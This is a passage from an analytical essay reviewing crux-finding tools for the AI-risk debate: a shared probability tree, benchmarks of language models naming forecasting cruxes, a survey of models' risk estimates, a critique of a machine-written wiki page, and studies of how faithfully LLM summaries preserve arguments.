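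Before comparing any numbers to find those cruxes, somebody would also have to decide which nodes in different networks mean the same thing, because AMTAIR builds a new set of nodes for each text. Even two people reading the same paper agreed on only 70% of the nodes, and networks extracted from Carlsmith and from one of his critics would overlap less.

### One tree for everybody

The AI Safety Camp's 2026 project on the "doom debate" avoids this problem by giving everyone the same nodes. Its website has a single tree, designed by hand, and users supply only the probabilities. Herrington, who led the team, describes the aim as "worldview independence", a structure that people can accept whatever they believe about AI. The team therefore built it from a rule of probability that nobody disputes:

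P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* | *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*E* | not *A*).

*E* is the event that worries the user, such as human extinction or the release of a bioweapon, within a period that the user chooses. *A* is a set of possible worlds. The tree applies the rule four times:

- Does AI make the event more likely?
- If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
- If from a single AI, does it have an internal model of the danger it is causing? A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power trusted to retaliate would not.
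- If it does have such a model, does it expect the danger to occur, or has it made a mistake?

The last question came out of the design work. The team noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want the harm it caused. Splitting the tree led them to consider powerful and otherwise well-aligned AIs that make errors, which they now think are much more likely than they did before. The first question is the hardest to define. They explain it as whether AI will, overall, add to existential risk or help people reduce it, but say they argued among themselves about the definition. So two users who enter 80% and 40% may differ partly because they interpret the question differently.

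Users who are unsure can enter a range for each value. The site can then calculate the best and worst cases or run a simulation in which the values vary independently. It also estimates how much the range of the total would shrink if users became more certain about one node.

### Swapping one value at a time

The site has two tools for finding which values matter. Sensitivity analysis takes one worldview and calculates how fast the total changes as each value changes. Crux analysis takes two worldviews, replaces one value in the first with the corresponding value from the second, then does the reverse.

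An invented example with only the first branch of the tree shows how they differ.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI-driven world | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Probability of catastrophe in such a world | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Probability of catastrophe in any other world | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.07 |

B's total is most sensitive to the third value. Raising that value by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the total, compared with 0.004 for the second value and 0.0005 for the first. But A and B agree on the third value, so it isn't a crux. Sensitivity analysis tests only how much a value affects the total, while crux analysis also tests whether A and B disagree about it.

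| Value swapped | A's total after adopting B's value | B's total after adopting A's value |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven world | 0.23 (down 0.18) | 0.09 (up 0.02) |
| Catastrophe in such a world | 0.09 (down 0.32) | 0.23 (up 0.16) |
| Catastrophe in any other world | 0.41 (no change) | 0.07 (no change) |

The second value is the bigger crux for both of them. The first matters a good deal to A but hardly at all to B, who thinks even an AI-driven world is fairly safe and so has little reason to care how likely it is. Both topics are worth discussing if B wants to change A's mind, but A would gain little by discussing the first to change B's.

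The effects don't add up to the 0.34 gap between A and B. A's two changes sum to 0.50 and B's to 0.18, because the total depends on the product of the first two values, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. If A adopts B's first value and then the second, the drops are 0.18 and 0.16. In the other order, they are 0.32 and 0.02. A reader who treats the site's bars as shares of the disagreement will therefore be misled. The site could instead average each value's effect over the two orders. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, would be 0.10 for the first value and 0.24 for the second. These add up to 0.34 and are the same whichever person changes their mind.

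When two people's worldviews are more similar, adopting the other's estimate changes each person's total risk by nearly the same amount. In an example from Herrington's team, A puts the risk from a world with several dangerous AIs at 10% and B puts it at 15%. A's total moves by 2.2 percentage points if A adopts B's figure, and B's total moves by 2.4 if B adopts A's. Dividing these changes by the five-point difference shows that A gives such a world a probability of about 44% and B about 48%.

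A swap is easier to calculate than value of information because it doesn't require forecasting the answer to a further question, but it is less informative about what to do next. B's 10% probability of catastrophe in an AI-driven world is a judgement that no observation before the event will confirm. The crux analysis can identify that number as the one to argue about, but A and B still have to work out the reasons for it.

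### Questions without a node

The tree offers limited help with that, as several readers pointed out when the team published it. One asked why it omitted whether AI would take off slowly or quickly, whether current alignment techniques would keep working, and whether governments would take the risk of extinction seriously. Another said their own estimate was most closely tied to their beliefs about the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous AI and the difficulty of alignment. Both thought the questions about an AI's internal model were irrelevant.

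A member of the team replied that they had included the internal-model question because "AI" also covers old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The team member added that users can change the period the tree covers. That helps people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, but the speed of takeoff is a separate question, and the team member did not address the difficulty of alignment. They conceded that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. The first reader accepted that too many questions would make the tree unwieldy.

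Crux analysis on a fixed tree can identify only cruxes that are nodes in the tree. Vera and Tomas, for example, disagree about whether people could switch off or correct a powerful AI, and the tree has no node for this. Suppose they count any world with such AI as AI-driven, and both think the danger is equally likely to come from one AI or from several. Their disagreement would then appear in both branches. Vera's total would fall by about 17 points if she adopted Tomas's estimate for either branch, and by about 35 if she adopted both. The analysis would show two medium-sized disagreements, but not that both come from a single question about control.

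The site also has preset worldviews for prominent figures, which a language model estimated from their public statements. Herrington's team says that the figures have not endorsed these presets and that the presets are included only for interest. This caution seems right, since few people have publicly given a probability that a dangerous AI would have an internal model of the danger. The language model has to supply those values itself, so a user who compares two presets may find a crux that neither person would recognise.

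## Whether language models can name cruxes themselves

The easiest alternative to designing a tree by hand is to ask a language model to name the cruxes of a dispute. It will answer in seconds on any subject, and the answer usually sounds sensible. In autumn 2026, two teams, both with members at the University of Chicago, published tests of how good such answers are.

Both teams used short-term forecasting questions on subjects such as elections, stolen jewels and basketball games, rather than on AI risk, so their results are only indirect evidence about disputes over a catastrophe this century.

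Each team also measured only one of the two things that make a claim a crux, which are disagreement about the claim and its effect on a forecast. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the answer to a question changes a forecast, whether or not anyone disagrees about the answer. Reber and colleagues look for questions on which forecasts differ, but don't measure how much each question matters.

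### Scoring a crux by how far the market moves

Dai and colleagues had eight models write one crux for each of 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events and the price of a "yes" bet serves as the market's probability. In one of their illustrations, the main question is whether the US will have a recession within two years. A good crux would be whether investment in AI data centres will stall in the next six months, because this is specific and bears on the economy. It would be worse to ask whether the economy will "show signs of weakness", because people could keep disagreeing about whether it had.

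For each main question, the researchers picked a window of up to 30 days and gave every model the same news articles, at most ten, all from before the window. They switched off web search and asked for a crux that would resolve within the window. The prompt ruled out repeating the main question with an earlier deadline. Another model then searched the news for each crux's answer and when it became known. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of a sample of these resolutions. The score depends on how much the market's average price changed between the 24 hours before the answer became known and the 24 hours after.

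The score is an estimate of value of information (VOI), which weighs the forecasts after a yes and after a no by how likely each answer is. A market reveals only one of the two forecasts, because only one answer comes true. Dai and colleagues get round this by scoring the change that did happen and averaging over many cruxes. If the price moves from *p* to *p*′, the score is

*p*′ log₂(*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)).

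This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one. In the earlier example, a forecaster at 20% gives a crux a 30% chance of yes, and would move to 40% on a yes and 11.4% on a no. A yes would score 0.151 bits and a no 0.038. The average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.30 × 0.151 + 0.70 × 0.038, or about 0.07 bits, which is the crux's VOI under the full formula. Over hundreds of cruxes, the shares that resolve yes and no will roughly match the forecast probabilities, so the average observed score approaches the average VOI.

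The argument works only if prices are right on average, so that events priced at 20% today still average 20% after the news arrives. Dai and colleagues checked this condition on 2,088 price changes and found that it held closely. But a single crux can score high or low by luck, so the method can rate a model but not an individual crux.

Scoring news by the fall in entropy would also give the right average, but it would give a negative score to any news that makes people less certain. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, the news scores −0.531 bits by the fall in entropy and 0.737 bits by the divergence.

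A crux that the resolving model could not settle scores zero. Leaving such cruxes out would have rewarded models for writing vague questions whenever they had no good idea. In a sample of 50 unresolvable cruxes, half depended on data that the news doesn't report. Others were easy to confirm but hard to rule out. One was whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *Time* in a certain period, and establishing a "no" would require checking every cover.

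### A narrow margin over chance

| Model | Score (bits) | 95% interval | Average price change (points) | Resolvable cruxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 | 2.7 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 | 2.4 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 | 2.3 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003–0.020 | 2.0 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005–0.018 | 2.1 | 92.5% |
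| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 | 1.9 | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.015 | 1.9 | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 | 1.9 | 93.9% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 | 1.9 | – |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 | 13.1 | – |

The random-timing row shows the score a crux would get if it were resolved at a random hour in the window. Only the top three models beat it by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for testing eight models. The difference is also small. The market moved by an average of 2.7 percentage points around the time Claude's cruxes were resolved, against 1.9 around a random hour. The last row uses the largest price movement in each window, which nobody could reliably have predicted, so models shouldn't be expected to match it.

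More capable models did better. Scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Dai and colleagues use the fall in entropy instead of the divergence, Claude stays first, but GPT-5.4 drops from third to sixth and GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from eighth to fourth. They prefer the divergence because it usually varies less when price changes are small. It still seems safest to conclude only that the best models are slightly better than chance and that the ranking of the others is uncertain. Newer models may do better, but Dai and colleagues could not fairly test a model that might have learned the answers in training.

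The score depends largely on timing. One main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the authorities announced two arrests, the market probability of a return rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. A reader would have learned much the same from either crux about what the return of the jewels depended on.

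Another main question was whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.3's crux was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. When news of the group's return broke, the market jumped, and the crux scored 0.502 bits. But a statement that the group was finished would also have counted as a yes. The market moved because of the content of the announcement, which the crux did not cover. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly attribute a price change to a crux, and in cases like this one the score overstates how informative the crux was.

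Their test with outside forecasters avoids this problem because the forecasters receive the crux and its answer directly. Three smaller models forecast each main question from news articles alone, then again with one crux and its eventual answer. With Claude's cruxes, their average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176 (always answering 50% would give 0.25). Cruxes from all eight models reduced the error, and those with higher market scores tended to reduce it more (correlation 0.65). GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only modestly, apparently because many were about announcements and stated intentions rather than actions.

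This is the better evidence that models can name useful questions, but the forecasters had also been told a fact from after the time of the forecast, and nearly any relevant fact of that kind might have helped. A comparison with facts picked at random from later news would show how much of the gain came from choosing the right question.

### Predicting where forecasts will disagree

Reber and colleagues asked whether a model can identify in advance which questions its own forecasts will differ on. If it can, researchers don't need to generate and compare dozens of forecasts.

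The test covered the 15 Metaculus events and 59 college basketball games. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, wrote nine forecasts of each game from the stored scouting reports. It also predicted the cruxes from all those reports, without seeing any forecast. For the Metaculus events, GPT-5.4, which is larger than the model that wrote the forecasts, predicted the cruxes from the question text alone.

The actual disagreements came from comparing the forecasts in pairs, so every crux is tied to two forecasts that differ on it. A single forecast can show which premises its conclusion depends on, but not which of those premises a forecast from another run would have contradicted.

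To match the predicted and discovered cruxes despite their different wording, Reber and colleagues drew 25 of each and pooled them. A reranker, a small model that rates how well two texts match, scored every pair on whether settling one crux would settle the other. A clustering program then grouped the most similar cruxes. The overlap is the share of groups that contain both predicted and discovered cruxes.

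An overlap is hard to interpret by itself because larger groups are more likely to contain both kinds of crux by chance. Reber and colleagues therefore kept the groups as they were, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" at random a thousand times, and recalculated the overlap each time. With 25 cruxes of each kind, a group of one can't contain both, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both after a shuffle, and a group of five has a 95% chance. The pooled cruxes formed about 20 groups for an average basketball game but only about five for an average Metaculus event, so the Metaculus groups were larger and their shuffled overlap was higher.

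| Source of the cruxes | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: shuffled | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Extracted from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes overlapped less than the shuffle in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Three open-weight models tested on the basketball games also predicted cruxes that overlapped less than the shuffle.

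Reber and colleagues write that the models "do worse than a random shuffle". The shuffle is a demanding standard because it shows the overlap to expect if the predicted and discovered cruxes came from a single pool. The models fell short because their predictions were mostly about different things from the discovered cruxes. Guessing would not have worked better, since a list of random questions would hardly overlap with them.

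Predicted cruxes that differ from the discovered ones are not necessarily worse. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one discovered crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March. The answer to the turnover question is a matter of record, and two forecasts may have differed on it only because one scouting report mentioned it and another didn't. Someone deciding how to bet might well prefer the question about free throws. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted cruxes read as sensible questions and that many may bear on the outcome.

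They also checked whether the predictions were too vague to match. When they asked for more specific cruxes, the share that stated a particular value rose from 32% to 97%, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap between the overlap and the shuffled overlap narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the shuffled overlap fell. Vagueness therefore explains at most some of the gap.

Language models name cruxes better after reading a single forecast than when predicting them in advance. To make the comparison fair, Reber and colleagues removed any discovered crux that came from a pair including that forecast. For the Metaculus events, the cruxes from one forecast were about as close to the discovered ones as a random sample would be. For the basketball games, they were slightly less close and matched only 28.6% of the discovered cruxes, against 37.8% after shuffling. One forecast gives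 a reasonable sample of the disagreements but can't reveal all of them. Even nine forecasts may not reveal them all, since the number of distinct cruxes per game was still growing steadily at the ninth.

A cheaper way to cover more cruxes may be to extract them from each forecast separately. When Reber and colleagues did this for the nine basketball forecasts and pooled the results, the overlap was 28.2%, against 30.8% after shuffling. The benefit thus seems to come mostly from having several forecasts, and less from comparing them in pairs. By their estimates, nine separate extractions would cost just over one cent per game, while the 36 pairwise comparisons cost six to eight cents. Comparing pairs does have the advantage of showing that two forecasts really disagree.

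The size of the gap is uncertain. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. The researchers also chose the reranker's instructions by how well its matches agreed with another model's judgements, not with people's. They caution that the model making the basketball predictions was small and that they tried only a few prompts. The model used for Metaculus was larger, but it never saw the search results behind the forecasts, so it was unlikely to guess some of the facts on which the forecasts disagreed.

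The most important caveat is that every crux counts equally. If the cruxes that a model fails to predict would barely change a forecast, missing them matters little. Reber and colleagues suggest weighting each crux by its value of information (VOI), but leave this to future work. Since the forecaster here is a model, a researcher could ask it for one forecast assuming the answer to a crux is yes, and another assuming it is no. That would test the same list of cruxes for both disagreement and importance, which neither team has done.

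### Simulated debates on AI risk

These results suggest that having a model argue a question several times works better than asking it once for a list of cruxes. For AI risk, this could take the form of a simulated debate in which several copies of a model, or several different models, argue about catastrophe while another program looks for the points on which they differ. Such a debate would take far less time than the roughly 1,200 hours people spent on the adversarial collaboration. But it can find only disagreements between the models, and they seem to have few about AI risk.

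In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

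Kauk averages five answers from each model, which hides some variation. The study's reliability figures suggest that single answers would be spread about a quarter more widely, but still far less widely than the researchers' answers. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates, and giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did.

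The agreement among the two hundred models is weak evidence about the risk itself. Kauk argues that their answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect published surveys and the way developers trained the models. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

It matters more for anyone who wants to simulate the debate. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant put the risk at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%. Those participants were forecasting a more narrowly defined event, so the comparison is rough, but both figures lie outside the range that covers 90% of the models. Models debating with default settings would therefore mostly hold moderate views. Their debate might explain why one person says 7% and another 13%, but it probably wouldn't explain why LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree.

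Models that give the same number may still give different reasons for it, and comparing their arguments could reveal those differences. But on at least one important point, their reasons also match. When Kauk asked each model to choose the most likely cause of the catastrophe from four options, 88% of answers were loss of control over AI, and almost none were malicious use. A debate among models might therefore never raise the question of whether the danger comes from human misuse or from AI acting on its own, which is one of the five questions that Truong and colleagues found dividing the guests on the Lex Fridman podcast.

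Kauk used a single prompt in English and did not ask the models to play a role, so different instructions might produce more variety. If a designer told one model to argue as a sceptic and another as a pessimist, the disagreement would come from what the models have learned about how sceptics and pessimists talk, much as it does with the AI-generated worldviews of public figures on the AI Safety Camp's site. A model might well leave out the premise that a real sceptic cares about most. It would probably be better to give each model a real person's interviews or essays to argue from, and ask that person whether the resulting cruxes are right.

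Scoring the cruxes would be difficult too. The method behind CruxBench requires a trustworthy price for the main question, though the question doesn't strictly have to resolve. Polymarket prices are fairly trustworthy because bettors can expect to collect their winnings within months. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct, so the price of such a bet would be a poor measure of the risk. Conditional forecasts from people, like those in the adversarial collaboration, seem the most practical substitute, but collecting them would take up much of the time the simulation was supposed to save.

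### A catalogue of cruxes that looks machine-written

The Longterm Wiki's *AI Accident Risk Cruxes* shows what readers can get when someone publishes such a list. The page, last edited in January 2026, covers questions about whether AI systems will fail in dangerous ways that nobody intended. It lists no author, but a language model probably wrote most of it, since its metadata includes a summary labelled as model-written and numerical scores for rigour and completeness. Its "Official Website" link leads to a Korean wiki's entry on a game called *Accident*, and its Wikipedia link leads to an article on the "accident triangle", a theory about industrial accidents. Almost certainly, no one checked these links.

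The format is good. Each entry gives a question, the main positions and who holds them, the research each position favours, and a summary of the current evidence. There is also a list of findings that would change people's minds. A newcomer could learn from the page in half an hour which subjects safety researchers argue about.

The numbers are much less reliable. One entry is about mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a network which pursues goals of its own. It lists three positions:

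| Position on mesa-optimisation | Probability | Named holders |
|---|---|---|
| Likely in advanced systems | 35–55% | Evan Hubinger, some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| Possible but uncertain | 30–40% | Paul Christiano |
| Unlikely | 15–25% | Some machine-learning researchers |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The page's overview presents them as different researchers' estimates of the same event, which would mean Hubinger's camp gives mesa-optimisation a 35–55% chance. But the midpoints of the three ranges (45%, 35% and 20%) add up to 100%, as if each range were the chance that one of the positions is correct. A diagram on the same page fits this second reading better, because it labels one arrow "Yes: 35-55%" and another "No: 15-25%". The entry gives no source for the ranges.

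The entry on deceptive alignment has the same problem. Deceptive alignment means that an AI behaves well in training while planning to pursue other goals later. The Longterm Wiki lists Yudkowsky as believing this is "very likely" in advanced systems, and puts 30–50% beside that view. The range is probably not his, since few people would call a 30% chance very likely, and the same page gives his estimate of overall catastrophe as more than 90%.

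The page has 42 external links, so readers can trace many of its claims to a source. But it has no footnotes, so a reader who wanted to check a number would have to work out which link, if any, it came from. The metadata for the links also contains mistakes, such as giving Field's survey of 111 experts the title "Roman Yampolskiy".

Some of the suggested evidence also restates the question. The first item on the list of things that would change minds about mesa-optimisation is clear evidence of mesa-optimisation in models. Such evidence would certainly change minds, but the CruxBench prompt told models not to restate the question in this way. The list also includes theoretical results on when ordinary training would produce a mesa-optimiser, which are more helpful because a researcher could start work on them now.

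These faults would be fairly easy to fix. An editor could delete every range that has no source and add a dated quotation for every view the page attributes to a named person. Until then, the page is a decent list of topics, but readers should check what Hubinger, Christiano or Yudkowsky wrote before repeating a number the page lists beside their names.

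## How much of the original reasoning survives in the map

A map can list the right topics and still get people's views on them wrong. The table uses invented statements to show six common errors. In the first five, the map loses something the speaker said, and in the sixth it adds something.

| Error | What the speaker says | What the map records |
|---|---|---|
| A condition disappears | "If companies keep racing each other, we'll lose control of AI." | People will lose control of AI. |
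| A hedge disappears | "Today's safety training might stop working on smarter systems." | Today's safety training will stop working on smarter systems. |
| Two claims become one | "AI could help someone build a virus. It could also escape our control." | AI could cause a catastrophe. |
| A graded view becomes yes or no | "I'd put extinction at about 8%." | Disagrees that AI will cause extinction. |
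| A rare argument disappears | "Insurers will rein in reckless developers before governments do." | Nothing |
| The map adds a premise | "We should pause, because nobody understands how these systems make decisions." | Nobody should use a technology they don't understand. |

Some of these errors make people appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose somebody else says, "If companies slow down, we'll keep control of AI." The first speaker in the table could agree, because they are describing different circumstances. If a tool drops the conditions, their claims contradict each other, and it may report a crux. Other errors hide real disagreements. A yes-or-no chart would put someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 8% on the same side as someone who thinks it is 0.01%. A map can also give a speaker somebody else's opinion, as Talk to the City did with Katja Grace.

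Researchers have measured most of these errors, but in scientific papers, parliamentary debates and public consultations, and not in arguments about AI risk.

### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten language models summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those in the study, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, 80 of its summaries had generalised conclusions.

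Across all the abstracts and prompts, the three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models ranged from about zero to 20%. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries. When the researchers set the randomness of the models' wording to zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion fell by 76%.

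Some of these changes are harmless, since few readers would mind "the drug reduces pain" in place of "the drug reduced pain". The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better or worse. Still, the study suggests that a map-maker can't fix the problem just by asking for accuracy.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not count lost conditions or missing words such as "probably", which matter most in forecasts about AI. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist that covers both, with questions such as whether a summary omits "may" or "suggests" and whether it presents a conditional claim as certain. A map-maker could apply the same questions to every claim on a map.

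### Missing objections in the European Parliament

A summary can also misrepresent a debate by leaving out one side's arguments, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, using European Parliament debates held between 2006 and 2008. The debates were about resolutions made up of numbered provisions, which gave the researchers fixed points for comparing a debate with its summary. They built one argument map from the transcript and another from the summary, each showing which arguments support or attack which provisions.

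Each provision gets a strength between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, and each argument from a speech starts at 0.2. If *n* arguments support a provision and nothing supports or attacks those arguments, their combined force is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Attacks combine in the same way, and the provision's strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × (force of support − force of attack).

With two arguments on each side, the strength is 0.5. If a summary leaves out both objections, it rises to 0.68.

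Cunningham and colleagues use five measures:

- **Relevance** is the share of arguments that connect to at least one provision.
- **Pro-con ratio** is the share of the arguments connected to a provision that count in its favour.
- **Acceptance consistency** is the share of provisions whose formal status stays the same. A provision is acceptable if it belongs to some set of arguments that contains no conflicts and can answer every attack.
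- **Balance consistency** is the share of provisions that stay on the same side of 0.5.
- **Accuracy** is the share of provisions whose strength changes by no more than 0.1.

They scored summaries of two debates by two models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku.

| Measure | Debate 1: Sonnet | Debate 1: Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet | Debate 2: Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
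| Average pro-con ratio (0.53 and 0.50 in the debates) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Acceptance consistency | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balance consistency | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

The perfect scores for acceptance mean little, because no provision was acceptable in the first place. The last two rows look alarming. In the second debate, one provision called for the EU to continue a programme to improve regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate but 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which kept three arguments for it and only one against. BERTScore, an ordinary measure of similarity in meaning, gave all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84, so it would not have revealed the problem.

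The evidence against Sonnet is weaker. In its summary, the same provision has a strength of 0.54, which fails the balance test even though 0.47 and 0.54 both indicate a close debate. Its average pro-con ratios also hardly differ from the originals. Part of the change in strength may come from shortening. By the formula above, forty arguments for a provision and twenty against give 0.51, because both forces are close to their maximum, while four for and two against give 0.62. A summary that reduced the first set to the second would therefore fail the accuracy test despite preserving the two-to-one ratio.

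The maps contain errors too. Cunningham and colleagues used Haiku to label which arguments support or attack others, and it labelled 68% of test pairs correctly. In Sonnet's summary, for example, Haiku wrongly labelled a remark that the report responds to growing problems in the EU's internal market as support for the regulation programme. The task is also hard for people, and the human coders agreed with each other 76.6% of the time.

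The method could work for AI risk if everyone used the same provisions, and Carlsmith's six premises would be a reasonable choice. A researcher could collect the arguments for and against each premise from a set of essays, do the same for a map of those essays, and check whether one side's objections were missing from the map.

Keeping the links between arguments also matters because models have trouble restoring them. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the arguments from a debate in order, without the links, and had them rank the arguments by strength. With a plain prompt, the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with rankings calculated from the full map. Worked examples raised this to 0.46 for short online debates, but only to 0.33 for a debate with 39 arguments. Newer models may do better, but readers given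 only a list of cruxes probably face the same difficulty.

### Valid arguments that nobody made

A reconstructed argument can be valid without being faithful to the original. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, which a program can check automatically. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with an older one. Both turn a written argument into a list of premises and a conclusion, and every reconstruction from both was valid. But when a language model judged which of two reconstructions was more faithful to the original, it chose the older system's only 21.4% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-5.2, working from a prompt alone, was nearly as faithful as the new system, winning 48.8% of comparisons, although only 80.8% of its reconstructions were valid.

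Ryu and colleagues divide faithfulness into accuracy, completeness and parsimony. A reconstruction is accurate if its premises and conclusion say what the author meant, complete if it includes every essential premise, and parsimonious if it includes no unnecessary ones. Lost conditions and hedges are failures of accuracy, and missing arguments are failures of completeness. An invented premise is harder to catch because, if the argument needs it, leaving it out would make the reconstruction incomplete, even if the author would have filled the gap differently.

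Many arguments about AI aren't meant to be deductively valid. For example, somebody might say that developers will probably overlook dangerous behaviour because they have overlooked it before. Ryu and colleagues make such arguments valid by adding a premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This turns a rough guide to the future into a rule, which a critic could refute without refuting what the speaker believes.

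On average, 41% of the premises in the reconstructions are implicit, meaning the model supplied them. PEEL has the same weakness. The comparisons also show only which reconstruction is better, not how often either is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the systems and judged them, although it was right about faithfulness in 89.5% of the comparisons that people checked.

Longer texts are harder to map faithfully. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* by Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), two people rated maps of 42 textbook arguments, most of them a few sentences long, and gave them an average of 2.92 out of 3 for faithfulness. On longer student essays, the system scored only 0.4 out of 100 for finding the right links. Much of that was because the scoring required the system to mark exactly the same passages as the human annotators. But even when the researchers supplied the correct passages,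 it scored 23, while an earlier system that had to find the passages itself scored 56. The maps also varied considerably between runs. Essays and interviews about AI risk are usually much longer than textbook exercises, so the lower scores are probably the better guide.

In summaries of long documents, omissions may be a bigger problem than false statements. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) cites research that found this for court opinions, where the important arguments are scattered over thousands of words. The arguments in a three-hour podcast are similarly scattered, and a person who checks only the claims on the map won't notice what is missing.

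### Can a second model check the map?

Many systems have another language model review a finished map. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this with 112 short texts that people had mapped. They made 404 faulty versions of these maps, each with one planted fault, such as a missing field, a link to a claim that doesn't exist, or a circle of claims that support each other. They showed each faulty map and each of the 112 correct ones to Gemini 3.7 Flash three times.

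The model found 97% of the circular arguments and every broken link. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct maps (9.8%), and it gave different verdicts on identical requests for 6.2% of the correct maps. An ordinary program found every planted fault and flagged no correct maps. It took about a thousandth of a second, compared with nearly three seconds for the model.

The false alarms were more common in maps that contained an exception, a claim that blocks an argument in some circumstances. The model wrongly flagged 13.8% of those maps and 5.6% of the rest, sometimes because it treated the exception as support. Arguments about AI often contain exceptions, such as "unless governments step in". A reviewer with the overall false-alarm rate would flag about 190 of PEEL's 1,943 conclusions even if all were right. The rate could be higher, since the test maps had only three to ten claims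 each.

Bąba and Chudziak tested whether a map is well formed, but not whether it matches the text. A map that attributed LeCun's opinions to Yampolskiy could pass all of their checks. They recommend using ordinary programs for the structure and reserving language models, and finally people, for questions of meaning. This seems sensible, although they haven't yet tested the whole arrangement.

### Rare opinions

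*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether summaries neglect people with unusual opinions. The researchers asked Americans about tariffs and about how AI has changed their lives, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They had 18 language models summarise the answers, then scored how well each summary represented each person.

The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used a program to find answers unlike others on the same side or the same topic. Under the first method, minority opinions scored lower for every model, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Under the second, the average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, and most models showed a gap. Random splits of the answers produced gaps of only 0.001 to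 0.002, so the effect seems real.

The gaps between the scores are also fairly small. The scores come from a program trained on people's ratings from 1 to 5. One point in those ratings equals 0.125 on the program's scale, so the gaps amount to between a sixth and two thirds of a point. The program's scores correlate with people's own ratings at only about 0.48, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller.

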